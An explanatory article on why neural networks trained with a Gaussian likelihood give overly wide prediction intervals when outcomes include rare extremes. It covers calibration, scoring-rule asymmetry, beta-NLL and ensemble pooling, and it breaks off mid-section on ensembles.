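# Overly wide prediction intervals from neural networks on extreme events

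## What do coverage, calibration and sharpness mean for a prediction interval?

A prediction interval is a range, issued before an outcome is known, that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. Forecasters issue such intervals for river flows, wind speeds and inflation because a single predicted number doesn't show how far off it may be. Neural networks can produce these intervals directly, but when the data contain rare extreme outcomes, the intervals sometimes become so wide that the user learns almost nothing. Pourkamali-Anaraki (2025), in *Probabilistic Neural Networks (PNNs) with t-Distributed Outputs*, blames the common assumption that outcomes follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution, because a network trained on that assumption has to raise its variance to account for the extremes. The same networks can also produce intervals that are too narrow.

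Suppose two neural networks each give a 90% prediction interval for tomorrow's peak flow in a river that runs through a city. The first interval is 180 to 260 cubic metres per second, and the second is 0 to 615. The peak turns out to be 230, so both intervals contain it. But if the city puts up its flood barriers at 400, only the first interval helps it decide whether to do so. Bern faces a real version of this problem on the river Aare, where *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025) forecasts the next day's flow from upstream rainfall and river levels. *QDeepGR4J* (2025), a study of Australian rivers, reports that the network's upper bound was far too high at some peaks.

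### How a network produces an interval

An ordinary regression network outputs only the predicted mean and is trained to minimise the squared error, which amounts to assuming that outcomes scatter equally widely for all inputs. *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression* (Nix and Weigend, 1994) added a second output for the variance, so that the predicted scatter could change with the inputs. An exponential function keeps this output positive. The variance output has its own hidden layer, which is connected to the inputs and to the hidden layer used for the mean. Most later versions just add a second output node to a single network, according to *Optimal Training of Mean Variance Estimation Neural Networks* (Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes, 2023). Both designs are mean-variance networks, which remain in everyday use, for instance in *Modelling magnetic material properties with uncertainty-aware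 neural networks* (Wager, Moustafa and colleagues, 2026).

The usual training loss is the Gaussian NLL, the negative log-likelihood of the outcome under a normal distribution. For one case with inputs x and outcome y, and without a constant that has no effect on training, it is

½ log σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / (2σ²(x))

where μ(x) is the predicted mean and σ²(x) the predicted variance. The second term penalises errors, and penalises them less where the predicted variance is large. On its own it would reward an infinite variance. The first term prevents this, because it grows with the variance.

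The river forecasts show the trade-off between the two terms of the loss. Both networks predict a mean of 220, one with a standard deviation of 24 and the other with 240. The peak of 230 is 10 away from the mean, which gives the narrow forecast a loss of 3.3 and the wide one 5.5. Had the peak been 320, the losses would have been 11.9 and 5.6. The narrow forecast's loss is therefore 2.2 lower when the peak is close to the mean, but 6.3 higher when it is far away. The training data contain only outcomes, not variances, so the network has to learn the variance from the squared errors of the mean.

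The interval is calculated from the two outputs and runs from μ − zσ to μ + zσ, where z depends on the nominal level, the stated probability of the interval. For a 90% interval z is 1.645, and for a 95% interval it is 1.96, so a 90% interval is 3.29 standard deviations wide. For the second river network this gives −175 to 615, which has to be cut off at zero because river flow cannot be negative. At any nominal level, the width depends only on σ, while the mean moves the interval up or down.

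Nix and Weigend first tested the method on artificial data with normally distributed noise. On 100,000 new cases, 94.6% of the errors were smaller than two predicted standard deviations, compared with 95.4% for an exact normal distribution. They then tested it on measurements of a laser's intensity, where the errors were not normal. The predicted standard deviations were too small for these data, and 88.0% of the errors on new cases were smaller than two predicted standard deviations.

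### Coverage, calibration and sharpness

Coverage is the fraction of outcomes that fall inside their prediction intervals. Mean interval width is the average distance between the upper and lower bounds. Both are easy to compute from past forecasts, but neither is very informative without the other. Pasche and colleagues note that the interval from minus infinity to plus infinity meets any coverage requirement but is of no practical use.

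Marginal coverage is the coverage averaged over all cases. Conditional coverage is the coverage among cases with given inputs, such as days after heavy rain. The two can differ a lot. Suppose that storm days make up 5% of the year, and that 90% intervals contain 92% of the peaks on other days but only half of the peaks on storm days. Marginal coverage is then 0.95 × 92% + 0.05 × 50%, or 89.9%, which is very close to the 90% target. The city needs conditional coverage, but Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* that no method can guarantee it for every input without strong assumptions about the data.

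A forecast is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies at every level, so 90% intervals should contain 90% of outcomes and 50% intervals should contain half. *Calibrated and Sharp Uncertainties in Deep Learning via Density Estimation* (Kuleshov and Deshpande, 2022) distinguishes this from a stricter requirement, that the probabilities also match the frequencies among cases that received the same forecast. For example, if several days share a forecast with a standard deviation of 240, the outcomes on those days must also have a standard deviation of 240. A network that predicts 240 on calm and stormy days alike could meet both requirements if the pooled outcomes had the right distribution, so even the stricter one does not force a network to distinguish calm days from stormy ones.

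A prediction interval is miscalibrated if it covers too many outcomes, just as it is if it covers too few. A 90% interval that contains 99.9% of outcomes has missed its target. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) states that a forecast which always gives a huge, vague interval can be perfectly calibrated, which is not strictly true. The paper is still right about the danger of relying on calibration alone, because the coverage of a 90% interval can exceed its target by at most ten percentage points, however wide the interval gets.

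Sharpness is how narrow the forecasts are, regardless of the outcomes. The usual measure is the mean interval width or the mean standard deviation. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, proposed that forecasters should maximise sharpness subject to calibration, a principle most of the field now follows.

Their simulation shows why forecasts should be judged on sharpness as well as calibration. In each of 10,000 rounds, the computer draws a number μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then draws the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. An "ideal" forecaster knows μ and issues the distribution from which the outcome is drawn. A "climatological" forecaster ignores μ and always issues the long-run distribution of outcomes, which has mean 0 and variance 2. Their 90% intervals had nearly the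 same coverage, 90.0% for the ideal forecaster and 90.7% for the climatological one, but the climatological forecaster's intervals were 41% wider (4.65 versus 3.29).

The condition in the principle matters too, because anyone can make intervals narrower. Ethier (2025), in *Heteroscedastic Neural Networks for Path Loss Prediction with Link-Specific Uncertainty*, trained a mean-variance network to predict how much a radio signal weakens on its way to the receiver. Its 95% intervals covered 95.1% of outcomes, with a mean width of 29.6 decibels. A rival network with one fixed width had narrower intervals, at 27.0 decibels, but they covered only 93.2% of outcomes. Ethier calls the rival overconfident. This is probably right, but the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the rival's coverage had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across the tests, more than its 1.8-point shortfall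 from 95%.

The narrowest forecast is not necessarily the best, even among forecasts that are calibrated on average. Gneiting and colleagues construct a pair of forecasts that are calibrated over two cases together but have less total variance than the true distributions. The forecast is too narrow in the case with more spread and too wide in the case with less. For a river, such a forecast would be too narrow on storm days and needlessly wide on calm ones.

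### Noise, ignorance and extreme events

An outcome can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the outcome, which varies even among cases with identical inputs. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, for example about conditions that are rare in the training data. Wager and colleagues illustrate the difference with a network trained on observations from two separate regions of a curve. Aleatoric uncertainty is high where the observations are noisy, no matter how many there are. In the gap between the regions, where there are no observations, the uncertainty is epistemic and more data would reduce it.

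Wager and colleagues add the variances from noise and ignorance, then take the square root to get the total standard deviation. If noise has a standard deviation of 24 and ignorance has one of 10, the total is 26, which is close to the larger part alone. A prediction interval has to allow for both, so it is wider than a confidence interval, which concerns only the position of the average outcome. *Practical Confidence and Prediction Intervals* shows that the prediction interval always encloses the confidence interval.

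Nix and Weigend wrote that the variance predicted by a mean-variance network is the sum of the noise and the model's misfit, because the method learns from the network's own errors. If the predicted mean is wrong somewhere, the interval widens there, even if the outcomes hardly scatter. Many papers nonetheless treat this variance as the aleatoric part of the uncertainty.

The line between noise and ignorance is not fixed either. Researchers use the two terms in different ways, as *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) notes critically, and what counts as noise depends on the model. According to *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), a richer model can find structure in what a simpler one treats as irreducible. New measurements can have the same effect, according to *JUCAL* (2026). More data of the same kind may not help at all. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible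 Kind* (2026) constructs a case in which no amount of ordinary training data removes the uncertainty, but a single observation of a different type does. The two terms are still useful for asking where an interval's width comes from, as long as nobody expects a network's output to divide neatly between them.

An extreme event here is a rare value in the tail of the outcome's distribution, such as an exceptionally high flow. Studies choose different thresholds for how rare it must be. *HydroDiffusion* (2025) assesses forecasts of high water using the 90th percentile of observed flow, which the river exceeds on one day in ten. Pasche and colleagues consider levels as high as one that the Aare should exceed about 1.4 times in 38 years.

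The definition concerns only the outcome, which the inputs may or may not signal in advance. The Aare forecasts use rainfall at six upstream locations over the previous ten days, so the inputs can signal a flood that follows a week of rain, but not one caused by a cloudburst after the forecast is issued. The inputs for the day of the cloudburst look like those for any other day, so the network can at best assign a small probability of flooding to all of those days. Adding a rain forecast to the inputs could help the network distinguish the day of the cloudburst from the others.

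### When is an interval too wide?

The true conditional distribution of the outcome is the distribution of outcomes over all cases with the same inputs that the network received. A prediction interval is too wide if it is wider than this distribution requires. For a 90% interval, the natural comparison is the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the distribution.

By this standard a wide interval can be correct. If the peak after a week of heavy rain could lie anywhere between 50 and 600, a forecast of 0 to 615 is reasonable and one of 180 to 260 is much too narrow. On a dry autumn day, 180 to 260 would be reasonable and 0 to 615 much too wide. The right width also depends on the available inputs. The climatological forecaster's intervals are 41% too wide for someone who has access to μ, but exactly right for someone who doesn't, and only better information could justify narrowing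 them.

Ethier's neural network for radio links predicted the largest variances for links with a clear line of sight because the training data contained very few of them, even though they are physically the easiest to predict. Ethier welcomes this as a sign of where to collect more data, and it is useful for that. But if signals on these links vary as little as the physics suggests, the intervals are still too wide, because they reflect the shortage of training data rather than how much the signal varies.

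The standard is hard to apply to real data because the true distribution is unknown. Each forecast can be compared with only one outcome, which cannot show how widely other possible outcomes would have varied. In simulations, the true distribution is known, so researchers can measure the excess width directly. With real data, they have to combine several measures. For example, *Nonnegativity Shapes Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) evaluates daily flow intervals for 42 Iowa catchments using coverage, misses above and below the interval, width, and a score that combines width and coverage.

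A network can predict the standard deviation correctly and still give a 90% interval that is too wide. If it assumes a normal distribution, its interval spans 3.29 standard deviations. The central 90% of the actual distribution can span far less when a few extreme outcomes account for most of the variance.

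## Why does a Gaussian likelihood ask for a large standard deviation when some outcomes are extreme?

A network minimises the Gaussian NLL by predicting a variance equal to the average squared error, and a few extreme outcomes can make up most of that average. The loss also penalises a variance that is too large less than one that is too small by the same factor, so the wider of two wrong forecasts often scores better.

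### The best variance is the average squared error

Take all the cases that share the same inputs, so that the network predicts the same mean μ and variance σ² for each of them. Let S be the average of (y − μ)² over these cases. The average loss is then

½ log σ² + S / (2σ²)

The loss's slope with respect to σ² is (σ² − S) / (2σ⁴), which is negative when σ² is below S and positive when it is above, so the loss has a single minimum at σ² = S. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) give the same slope in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, and *Emergent Latent-State Computation under Stochastic Volatility* (2026) contains a short proof that the minimum is unique. That proof starts from normally distributed financial returns but uses only their variance, so the result holds for outcomes with any distribution, as long as S is finite.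 *Gaussian Neural Networks* (2026) accordingly treats training a variance output as a way to learn the model's expected error.

S is the sum that Nix and Weigend described: the true variance of the outcomes (noise) plus the squared error of the predicted mean (misfit). Suppose a river's peak flow has a true standard deviation of 24 cubic metres per second, but the network's predicted mean is off by 32. Then S is 24² + 32², or 1,600, and the best standard deviation is its square root, 40. The interval is two-thirds wider than it would be with the correct mean.

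Sluijterman and colleagues give a more drastic example with two groups of 100 points. One group has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the other has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The model fits a separate variance to each group but a single mean to both. The loss has a local minimum with the mean near 2, where the second group's fitted standard deviation is about 3, or about thirty times its true value. Training can get stuck at such a minimum, where the wrong mean inflates the standard deviation, but extreme outcomes inflate it even if the mean is perfect.

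### A few extremes supply most of the variance

Squaring gives large errors disproportionate weight. If 99 errors have an average square of 1 and the hundredth error is 10, the average square of all 100 is 1.99, and the best standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.41. If the hundredth error is 20, it rises to 2.23. During training, when the predicted variance is 1, the slope of the loss for an outcome 10 away from the mean pushes the variance up 99 times as hard as the slope for an outcome exactly at the mean pushes it down.

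In the hidden-extremes example, every outcome comes from a normal distribution with a mean of zero. The standard deviation is 1 for 95% of cases and 10 for the other 5%. The inputs do not show which cases are which, as when a cloudburst develops after the forecast is made, so the network has to issue the same forecast for all of them. The overall variance is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100, or 5.95, which gives a standard deviation of 2.44. The extreme group makes up 5% of the cases but contributes 84% of the variance, compared with 34% of the average absolute error.

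With a standard deviation of 2.44, the 90% interval runs from −4.01 to 4.01 and covers 96.6% of outcomes. An interval of ±1.88 would cover 90%. The network's interval is therefore 2.1 times as wide as necessary, even though the network has learned the mean and the variance perfectly.

Reducing the standard deviation from 2.44 to 1.14 would produce the ±1.88 interval and lower the average loss on ordinary cases from 0.98 to 0.52, but it would raise the average loss on extreme cases from 9.3 to 38.5. The average over all cases would rise from 1.39 to 2.42, so training moves the network back towards the wide forecast.

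The excess width grows quickly as the extremes get larger. If the 5% had a standard deviation of 5 instead of 10, the Gaussian 90% interval would be ±2.44 and the necessary one ±1.83. With a standard deviation of 20, the Gaussian interval would be ±7.53 and the necessary one ±1.91. The necessary interval hardly changes because a 90% interval can leave out 10% of outcomes and only 5% are extreme, so ±1.94 would be enough even if the extremes were infinitely far away.

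In the hidden-extremes example, the variance is correct, and the error comes from the factor of 1.645, which is right only for a normal distribution. Some papers instead describe the problem as an overestimated variance. Roordink and Hess, in *Scoring rule nets*, write that regression models fitted by maximum likelihood (here, by minimising the NLL) sometimes overestimate the variance "to an unacceptable degree". Pourkamali-Anaraki argues that a Gaussian network must overestimate the variance to keep its intervals calibrated, but calibration does not affect the result in this example because the loss contains no term for coverage.

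### Too wide at 90%, too narrow at 99.9%

The same standard deviation sets the interval at every nominal level, but not all of these intervals are too wide. The table shows the hidden-extremes example at five levels.

| Nominal level | Gaussian interval | Its actual coverage | Interval that would meet the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | ±1.65 | 86.2% | ±0.71 |
| 90% | ±4.01 | 96.6% | ±1.88 |
| 95% | ±4.78 | 96.8% | ±2.56 |
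| 99% | ±6.28 | 97.4% | ±12.8 |
| 99.9% | ±8.03 | 97.9% | ±23.3 |

The Gaussian interval is too wide at nominal levels below 97.0% and too narrow at levels above it. At 97.0%, the interval is ±5.30 and its coverage is correct. An interval of ±4 contains practically all ordinary outcomes, so widening it further adds only extreme outcomes, and adds them slowly. Actual coverage therefore rises by little more than one percentage point between the 90% and 99.9% levels.

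According to *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), letting the standard deviation of a normal distribution vary at random makes values near the centre and far out in the tails more likely, and values in between less likely. In the hidden-extremes example, the outcomes are likewise denser than the fitted normal curve predicts within 1.43 of the mean and beyond 7.47, and sparser between those distances. The Gaussian forecast therefore assigns a lot of probability to moderately large outcomes that rarely happen.

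The same forecast can therefore give a city on a river a 90% interval that is too wide for deciding whether to put up flood barriers tomorrow, and a 99.9% interval whose upper end is too low for deciding how high to build them. Dividing the standard deviation by 2.1 would correct the 90% interval, but it would lower the coverage of the 99.9% interval from 97.9% to 96.4%.

Banks face the same problem with value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a small stated probability. This limit is one-sided, so a 95% value at risk corresponds to the lower end of a 90% prediction interval. *Risk measures and Margining control* (2016) compares the normal distribution with a Student t distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails, similar to those of market returns. When both are scaled to the same variance, the 5% quantile is −1.60 for the t distribution and −1.65 for the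 normal, and the 1% quantiles are −2.54 and −2.33. For such returns, a Gaussian 90% interval would be only 3% too wide, and a 98% interval would be about 8% too narrow.

*Value-at-Risk and Tsallis statistics* finds a similar switch in real returns from aerospace shares, where a normal model overstates the risk at confidence levels below 97% and grossly understates it above 99%. These levels correspond to 94% and 98% for two-sided intervals. *Evaluating the RiskMetrics Methodology in Measuring Volatility and Value-at-Risk in Financial Markets* attributes the success of a popular risk model based on the normal distribution to the practice of checking it at 95%, where heavy tails make little difference. Heavy tails alone therefore do not make a 90% interval uselessly wide. An interval becomes that wide only if a small group of outcomes is far more spread out than the rest, as in the hidden-extremes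 example.

### A variance that is too small costs more than one that is too large

The Gaussian NLL is a special case of the log score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast assigns to the outcome. The log score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that no forecast scores better on average than the true distribution (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*). This property does not determine which of two wrong forecasts scores better.

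For the Gaussian NLL the comparison follows from the average loss above. If the predicted variance is k times the best one, the loss exceeds its minimum by

½ (log k + 1/k − 1)

Halving the variance from its correct value raises the expected negative log-likelihood by 0.153, while doubling it adds only 0.097. The gap widens for larger errors: half the right standard deviation adds 0.81, and twice the right one adds 0.32. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, derive a formula for the break-even points, which shows that a normal forecast with half the right standard deviation scores the same as one with 3.55 times the right one.

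Not all proper scoring rules share this asymmetry. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the forecast's cumulative distribution with a step from 0 to 1 at the outcome, and adds up the squared differences. When outcomes are normal with a standard deviation of 1, halving the forecast variance raises the average CRPS by 0.014 and doubling it raises it by 0.020, so the score penalizes the narrow forecast less.

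Buchweitz and colleagues prove that the CRPS behaves this way for every scale family, a set of distributions that differ only in how far they are stretched. The excess CRPS is the squared difference between the forecast's cumulative curve and the true one, added up over all values, so swapping the forecast and the truth doesn't change it. Stretching both distributions by some factor multiplies the excess by that factor. So a forecast with twice the right width has exactly twice the excess of one with half the right width.

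Whether the log score penalizes overestimation or underestimation more depends on the distribution and the parameter. Within the normal, exponential, Laplace, Weibull and gamma scale families, it penalizes overestimating the scale less than underestimating it by the same factor. It penalizes both errors equally for the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no finite variance. Overestimation is penalized more in the inverse gamma family, and also for parameters that change a distribution's shape rather than its scale, such as those of the Pareto and beta families.

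These exceptions concern forecasts that have the same shape as the outcomes. A mean-variance network issues a normal forecast whatever the outcomes' shape, so a different result in the paper applies to it. Buchweitz and colleagues show that the Dawid–Sebastiani loss, which depends only on the forecast's mean and variance and is exactly twice the Gaussian NLL used here, always penalises overestimating the scale less than underestimating it, provided that the variance is finite.

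The asymmetry also appears in real forecasts. The Covid-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly predictions of deaths in each US state, one to four weeks ahead. Among ten leading forecasters, the four with the widest forecasts ranked an average of two places higher under the log score than under the CRPS, and none ranked lower. The four with the narrowest forecasts ranked an average of 1.75 places lower under the log score, and none ranked higher. The M5 competition, in which almost 900 teams predicted retail sales, showed the same pattern among the 50 teams whose forecasts the organisers published.

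These rankings show that the choice of score can change which forecaster wins. We can't tell from them whether the wide forecasts were too wide, because nobody knows the true distributions. In both cases, computing the log score also required turning a handful of quantiles into a full density, which may have affected the results.

Buchweitz and colleagues tested this more directly on 30 climate models, comparing each model's distribution of monthly maximum summer temperatures with the observed one at 3,055 locations. Replacing spreads that were too large with spreads too small by the same factor lowered the average excess CRPS for all 30 models. Replacing spreads that were too small with spreads too large by the same factor lowered the average excess log score for all 30. The simulated and observed distributions did not belong to the same family, so the asymmetry evidently extends beyond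 the cases the theorems cover.

The log score does not reward width for its own sake. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) found that the score is good at exposing forecasts that are less uncertain than they should be. The paper also notes that when two forecasts are both too uncertain, the score tends to favour the less uncertain one.

### Wrong shape or lopsided penalty?

A wrong distributional shape and a lopsided penalty can both leave a network with wide intervals, but in different ways. In the hidden-extremes example, the shape is wrong, and the best Gaussian forecast has a standard deviation of 2.44 no matter how much data the network has or how well it trains. The lopsided penalty doesn't change where the minimum lies. If the network could forecast a distribution with the same shape as the outcomes, the log score would be lowest for the true distribution, and the 90% interval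 would be ±1.88.

Weather forecasters met the problem in much simpler models. *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation* (Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, 2005) fitted a Gaussian regression with only eight coefficients to temperature forecasts for the Pacific Northwest. With maximum likelihood, the model's two-thirds intervals covered 72.7% of outcomes and were 5.92 degrees wide on average. Minimising the CRPS instead gave 68.6% coverage and an average width of 5.43 degrees. For air pressure the difference was smaller, with 68.1% coverage under maximum likelihood and 65.9% under the CRPS. The paper concluded that maximum likelihood tends to give unnecessarily wide intervals. It noted that the log score grows with the square of the normalised residual (the error divided by the predicted standard deviation), whereas the CRPS grows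 only in proportion to it.

This comparison alone does not show whether the shape or the penalty caused the difference. Gebetsberger, Messner and colleagues (2018), in *Estimation Methods for Nonhomogeneous Regression Models*, separated the two by changing the shape. They used temperature forecasts for 11 sites in central Europe. At an Alpine site studied in detail, Gaussian regressions again had wider 90% intervals when fitted with the log score than with the CRPS. When a Student t distribution replaced the Gaussian, the two scores gave almost the same intervals. If the lopsided penalties had caused the difference, it should have persisted, because the two scores' penalties are still lopsided in opposite directions.

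Their simulation supports this explanation. They drew 5,000 outcomes from a logistic distribution, which has somewhat heavier tails than the normal, and repeated this 1,000 times. Gaussian regressions fitted with the log score had a larger spread than those fitted with the CRPS. The Gaussian regressions were still miscalibrated even with 50,000 outcomes. Regressions that assumed a logistic distribution recovered the true coefficients with either score, slightly more precisely with the log score. The choice of score matters much more in the hidden-extremes example, where the Gaussian forecast with the lowest CRPS has a standard deviation of only 1.10.

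A forecast with the wrong shape also explains a result that Buchweitz and colleagues present as a consequence of asymmetric penalties. They consider a forecaster who knows the scale of past outcomes but expects future ones to have a different, unknown scale, equally likely to be larger or smaller by any given factor. Under the log score, this forecaster should widen the forecast. If half of the future outcomes have a standard deviation of 0.5 and half have one of 2, the best normal forecast has a standard deviation of 1.46, not 1. This is the square root of the average variance, the same rule that gave 2.44 in the hidden-extremes example. A forecaster who knew how the scale varied and could issue a mixture of the two distributions would have no reason to widen either of them.

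The lopsided penalty matters when the best forecast is unavailable and developers must choose between flawed ones, as when they compare several trained networks and keep the one with the lowest NLL on held-out data. Sluijterman and colleagues, for example, used the held-out log-likelihood to choose how strongly to smooth the mean and the variance. If one setting had produced half the right standard deviation and another had produced double, they would have chosen the second.

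The asymmetry is small when the candidate standard deviations are nearly right. One that is too large by a factor of 1.1 raises the expected loss by 0.0085, and one that is too small by the same factor raises it by 0.0097. Noise in a test set would easily hide that difference. The asymmetry matters only when the standard deviation is far off, which is most likely for inputs with few training cases, such as storm days.

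## How do training and ensembling widen the intervals further, and when do they make them too narrow?

When a few outcomes are extreme, even the Gaussian forecast with the lowest loss can be too wide, and training can widen it further. The loss gives less weight to cases with a large predicted variance, so a network may stop learning about rare cases before it has used the information in their inputs. Combining several networks can widen the intervals again. Intervals become too narrow when a network memorises its training data, because the predicted variance then shrinks towards zero.

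### Why a large predicted variance slows learning

Training adjusts each output against the slope of the loss. For a single case, the Gaussian NLL has these two slopes:

- for the mean, (μ − y) / σ²
- for the variance, (σ² − (y − μ)²) / (2σ⁴)

For a single case, the slope of the Gaussian NLL with respect to the predicted variance is the one given in the previous section. The slope with respect to the predicted mean is the prediction error divided by the predicted variance. Squared-error training uses the error alone, so cases with larger errors influence the mean more. Under the Gaussian NLL, the predicted variance tends towards the squared error, so the size of the slope tends towards one divided by the size of the error. Seitzer and colleagues point out that the cases the network already predicts well then have the most influence.

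Suppose a neural network that predicts river flow is typically off by 24 cubic metres per second on calm days and by 240 on storm days, because it has not yet learned how heavy rain turns into flow. Under squared error, a storm day pulls ten times as hard on the network's predictions as a calm day. Once the network predicts standard deviations of 24 for calm days and 240 for storm days, a storm day pulls only a tenth as hard as a calm day. If storm days make up 5% of the data, their share of the total pull drops from 34% to 0.5%.

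This creates a feedback loop. The network fits a rare region badly, so its predicted variance there rises to match the errors. The higher variance reduces the region's weight in training, and most of each update goes to cases the network already predicts well. Their errors and variances fall further, which raises their weight. The network doesn't learn the signal in the rare region, so its predicted variance includes that signal as noise. The intervals there can still have the right coverage, because their width matches the errors, but a network that had learned the signal could give narrower ones from the same inputs.

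The variance also adapts faster than the mean. If the network outputs the variance through an exponential, as Nix and Weigend's did, the slope of the loss with respect to log σ² is ½(1 − (y − μ)²/σ²). An error of two standard deviations gives a slope of −1.5 whether the standard deviation is 24 or 240. The variance can therefore adjust to errors at any scale, while the slope for the mean shrinks as the standard deviation grows.

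### A sine curve, a sliding object and two isolated points

Earlier researchers had noticed that the Gaussian NLL favours regions with little noise. *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks* (Stirn, Wessels and colleagues, 2022) credits Seitzer's group with recognising that the loss also neglects low-noise cases that the network predicts badly.

Seitzer and colleagues demonstrated this on a curve that should be easy to learn, y = 0.4 sin(2πx) plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. A network trained with squared error reached the best possible fit in about 100,000 updates, while one trained with the Gaussian NLL still misfitted the curve after ten million. Changing the optimiser, the architecture or the training settings did not solve the problem.

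The network first learned roughly the best straight line, with a predicted variance that matched the errors around it. Errors above and below the line cancelled out, so training did little to move the network away from it. The network then began to fit the waves from one end of the curve, and its predicted variance shrank there. A flat line through complete waves has a typical error of 0.28, 28 times the true noise, so the weights on fitted and unfitted regions can become very different.

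For the mean, dividing by the variance is equivalent to training on squared error with each case sampled with probability proportional to 1/σ². In the badly fitted part of the curve, this probability fell from 10⁻³, the value under uniform sampling, to 10⁻⁵. The correct curve still minimised the loss, but progress towards it had almost stopped.

The group found the same pattern in a task where a network predicts how an object will slide after a simulated agent acts. The network fitted easy cases very accurately and assigned high uncertainty to a fraction of the others. These uncertain cases were the most important ones, because they captured the non-trivial physical interactions. The typical error on test data was 0.0192 after training with the Gaussian NLL and 0.0068 with squared error.

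An experiment by Stirn and colleagues is closer to the problem of extreme events. They generated 500 points, nearly all with inputs between 2.5 and 7.5, and placed one isolated point on either side, at 0.5 and 9.5. A network trained with the Gaussian NLL quickly fitted most of the data but had a large error at 9.5. It raised the variance there and never fitted the point. The isolated outcomes lay exactly on the true curve, so treating the error as noise was wrong. With real data, a researcher could not tell from a single observation whether it was noise or signal.

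### How common is the problem?

Stirn and colleagues also compared the two losses on standard benchmarks, scaled so that always predicting the average gives an error of about 1. On yacht hull resistance, the error was 0.657 with the Gaussian NLL and 0.0226 with squared error. On a naval dataset, the errors were 0.533 and 0.0247. On red wine quality, both losses gave 0.769. The yacht and naval outcomes are almost fully predictable, so regions the network has fitted can have a tiny variance and therefore a huge weight. Wine ratings are noisy everywhere, which limits how much the weights can differ.

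In *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) trained networks on molecules, photographs of faces, house prices and songs. They found that networks trained with the Gaussian NLL generally predicted the mean about as accurately as those trained with squared error. They suspect that other researchers got less accurate means with the NLL by stopping training when the NLL on held-out data was lowest, before the mean had converged.

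Early stopping may explain some benchmark results, but not a sine curve that a network still misfits after ten million updates. Network size probably matters too. In the sine experiments, larger networks and larger learning rates tended to do better, and Jordahn's group used networks with enough capacity to fit every training case. A network that fits the rare region early, before the variance has risen much, can avoid the loop. Low noise alone is therefore not enough to cause the problem, since the molecular properties in the group's data are calculated and contain practically no measurement noise.

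### Restoring the lost weight

To counter the loop, Seitzer and colleagues proposed β-NLL, which multiplies the loss of each case by σ^(2β). The training software treats this factor as a constant, so the network cannot lower the loss by changing it. The slope for the mean becomes (μ − y) / σ^(2−2β). A β of 0 gives the ordinary Gaussian NLL, and a β of 1 gives the squared-error slope. At 0.5, the slope is the error divided by the standard deviation instead of the variance, so a calm day and a storm day in the river example have equal influence on the predicted mean. The best variance for each input is still the average squared error.

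With β at 0.5, the error in the sliding task fell from 0.0192 to 0.0064, and the average log-likelihood (higher is better) rose from 7.97 to 9.28. With β at 1, the error was similar, at 0.0074, but the log-likelihood was only 6.58. The same trade-off appeared on 12 benchmark datasets, where a β of 1 was among the best methods for the mean on nine datasets but for the likelihood on only two. A β of 0.5 was among the best on seven and five, respectively, and the ordinary Gaussian NLL on five and three.

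The user therefore has to choose β according to why the variance is high. If flows on storm days really scatter ten times as widely as on calm days, a storm day carries only a hundredth as much information about a shared mean, and the ordinary loss weights it correctly. Raising β would then make the estimated mean noisier. If the scatter is instead signal that the network has not learned, raising β helps. β-NLL did not fully solve the problem of the isolated point at β = 0.5, but it did at β = 1.

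Stirn and colleagues removed the choice by multiplying the slope for the mean by the predicted variance, which cancels the division by that variance and leaves the squared-error slope. Their method also prevents the variance output from influencing the layers it shares with the mean. From the same random start, the mean gets the same updates as in a network without a variance output. They call this training "faithful" because adding the variance cannot make the mean less accurate.

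Training the layers for the mean alone cannot make the mean more accurate than that of a network without a variance output. Stirn and colleagues report a few cases in which β-NLL did better than that network, which their own method cannot do. Training for the mean alone can also lose information about the variance. Jordahn and colleagues give an example with two inputs, where one affects only the mean and the other only the spread. Nothing in this training makes the layers keep the second input. For a river, that input could be a measurement that signals an unusually uncertain day without shifting the expected peak. Without it, the network has to give certain and uncertain days similar intervals.

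### Combining networks adds their disagreement

A deep ensemble trains several networks from different random starting values, so their forecasts differ somewhat. Combining the forecasts usually makes the mean more accurate, but the effect on the interval depends on the method.

Pooling averages the probabilities that the networks assign to each outcome. If network i predicts mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ², and μ̄ is the average of the means, then

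pooled variance = average of σᵢ² + average of (μᵢ − μ̄)²

The second term is the spread of the means. In *Aggregating Distribution Forecasts from Deep Ensembles*, Schulz, Köhler and Lerch (2026) illustrate this with two normal forecasts that have means of 7 and 10 and standard deviations of 1. The pooled variance is 1 + 2.25, or 3.25, and the pooled 90% interval runs from 5.72 to 11.28, 69% wider than either original interval. Forecasters can instead average the quantiles. For normal forecasts, this averages the means and the standard deviations, giving a normal forecast with a mean of 8.5 and a standard deviation of 1.

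Pooling adds the spread of the networks' means to their average variance. This spread reflects what the networks have not learned, but a variance that matches a network's expected squared error already includes that network's misfit, so pooling counts part of the misfit twice. The averaged mean has a lower expected squared error than the networks have on average, and the difference is exactly the spread. If every network's variance was correct for its own errors, the pooled variance is therefore too large by twice the spread.

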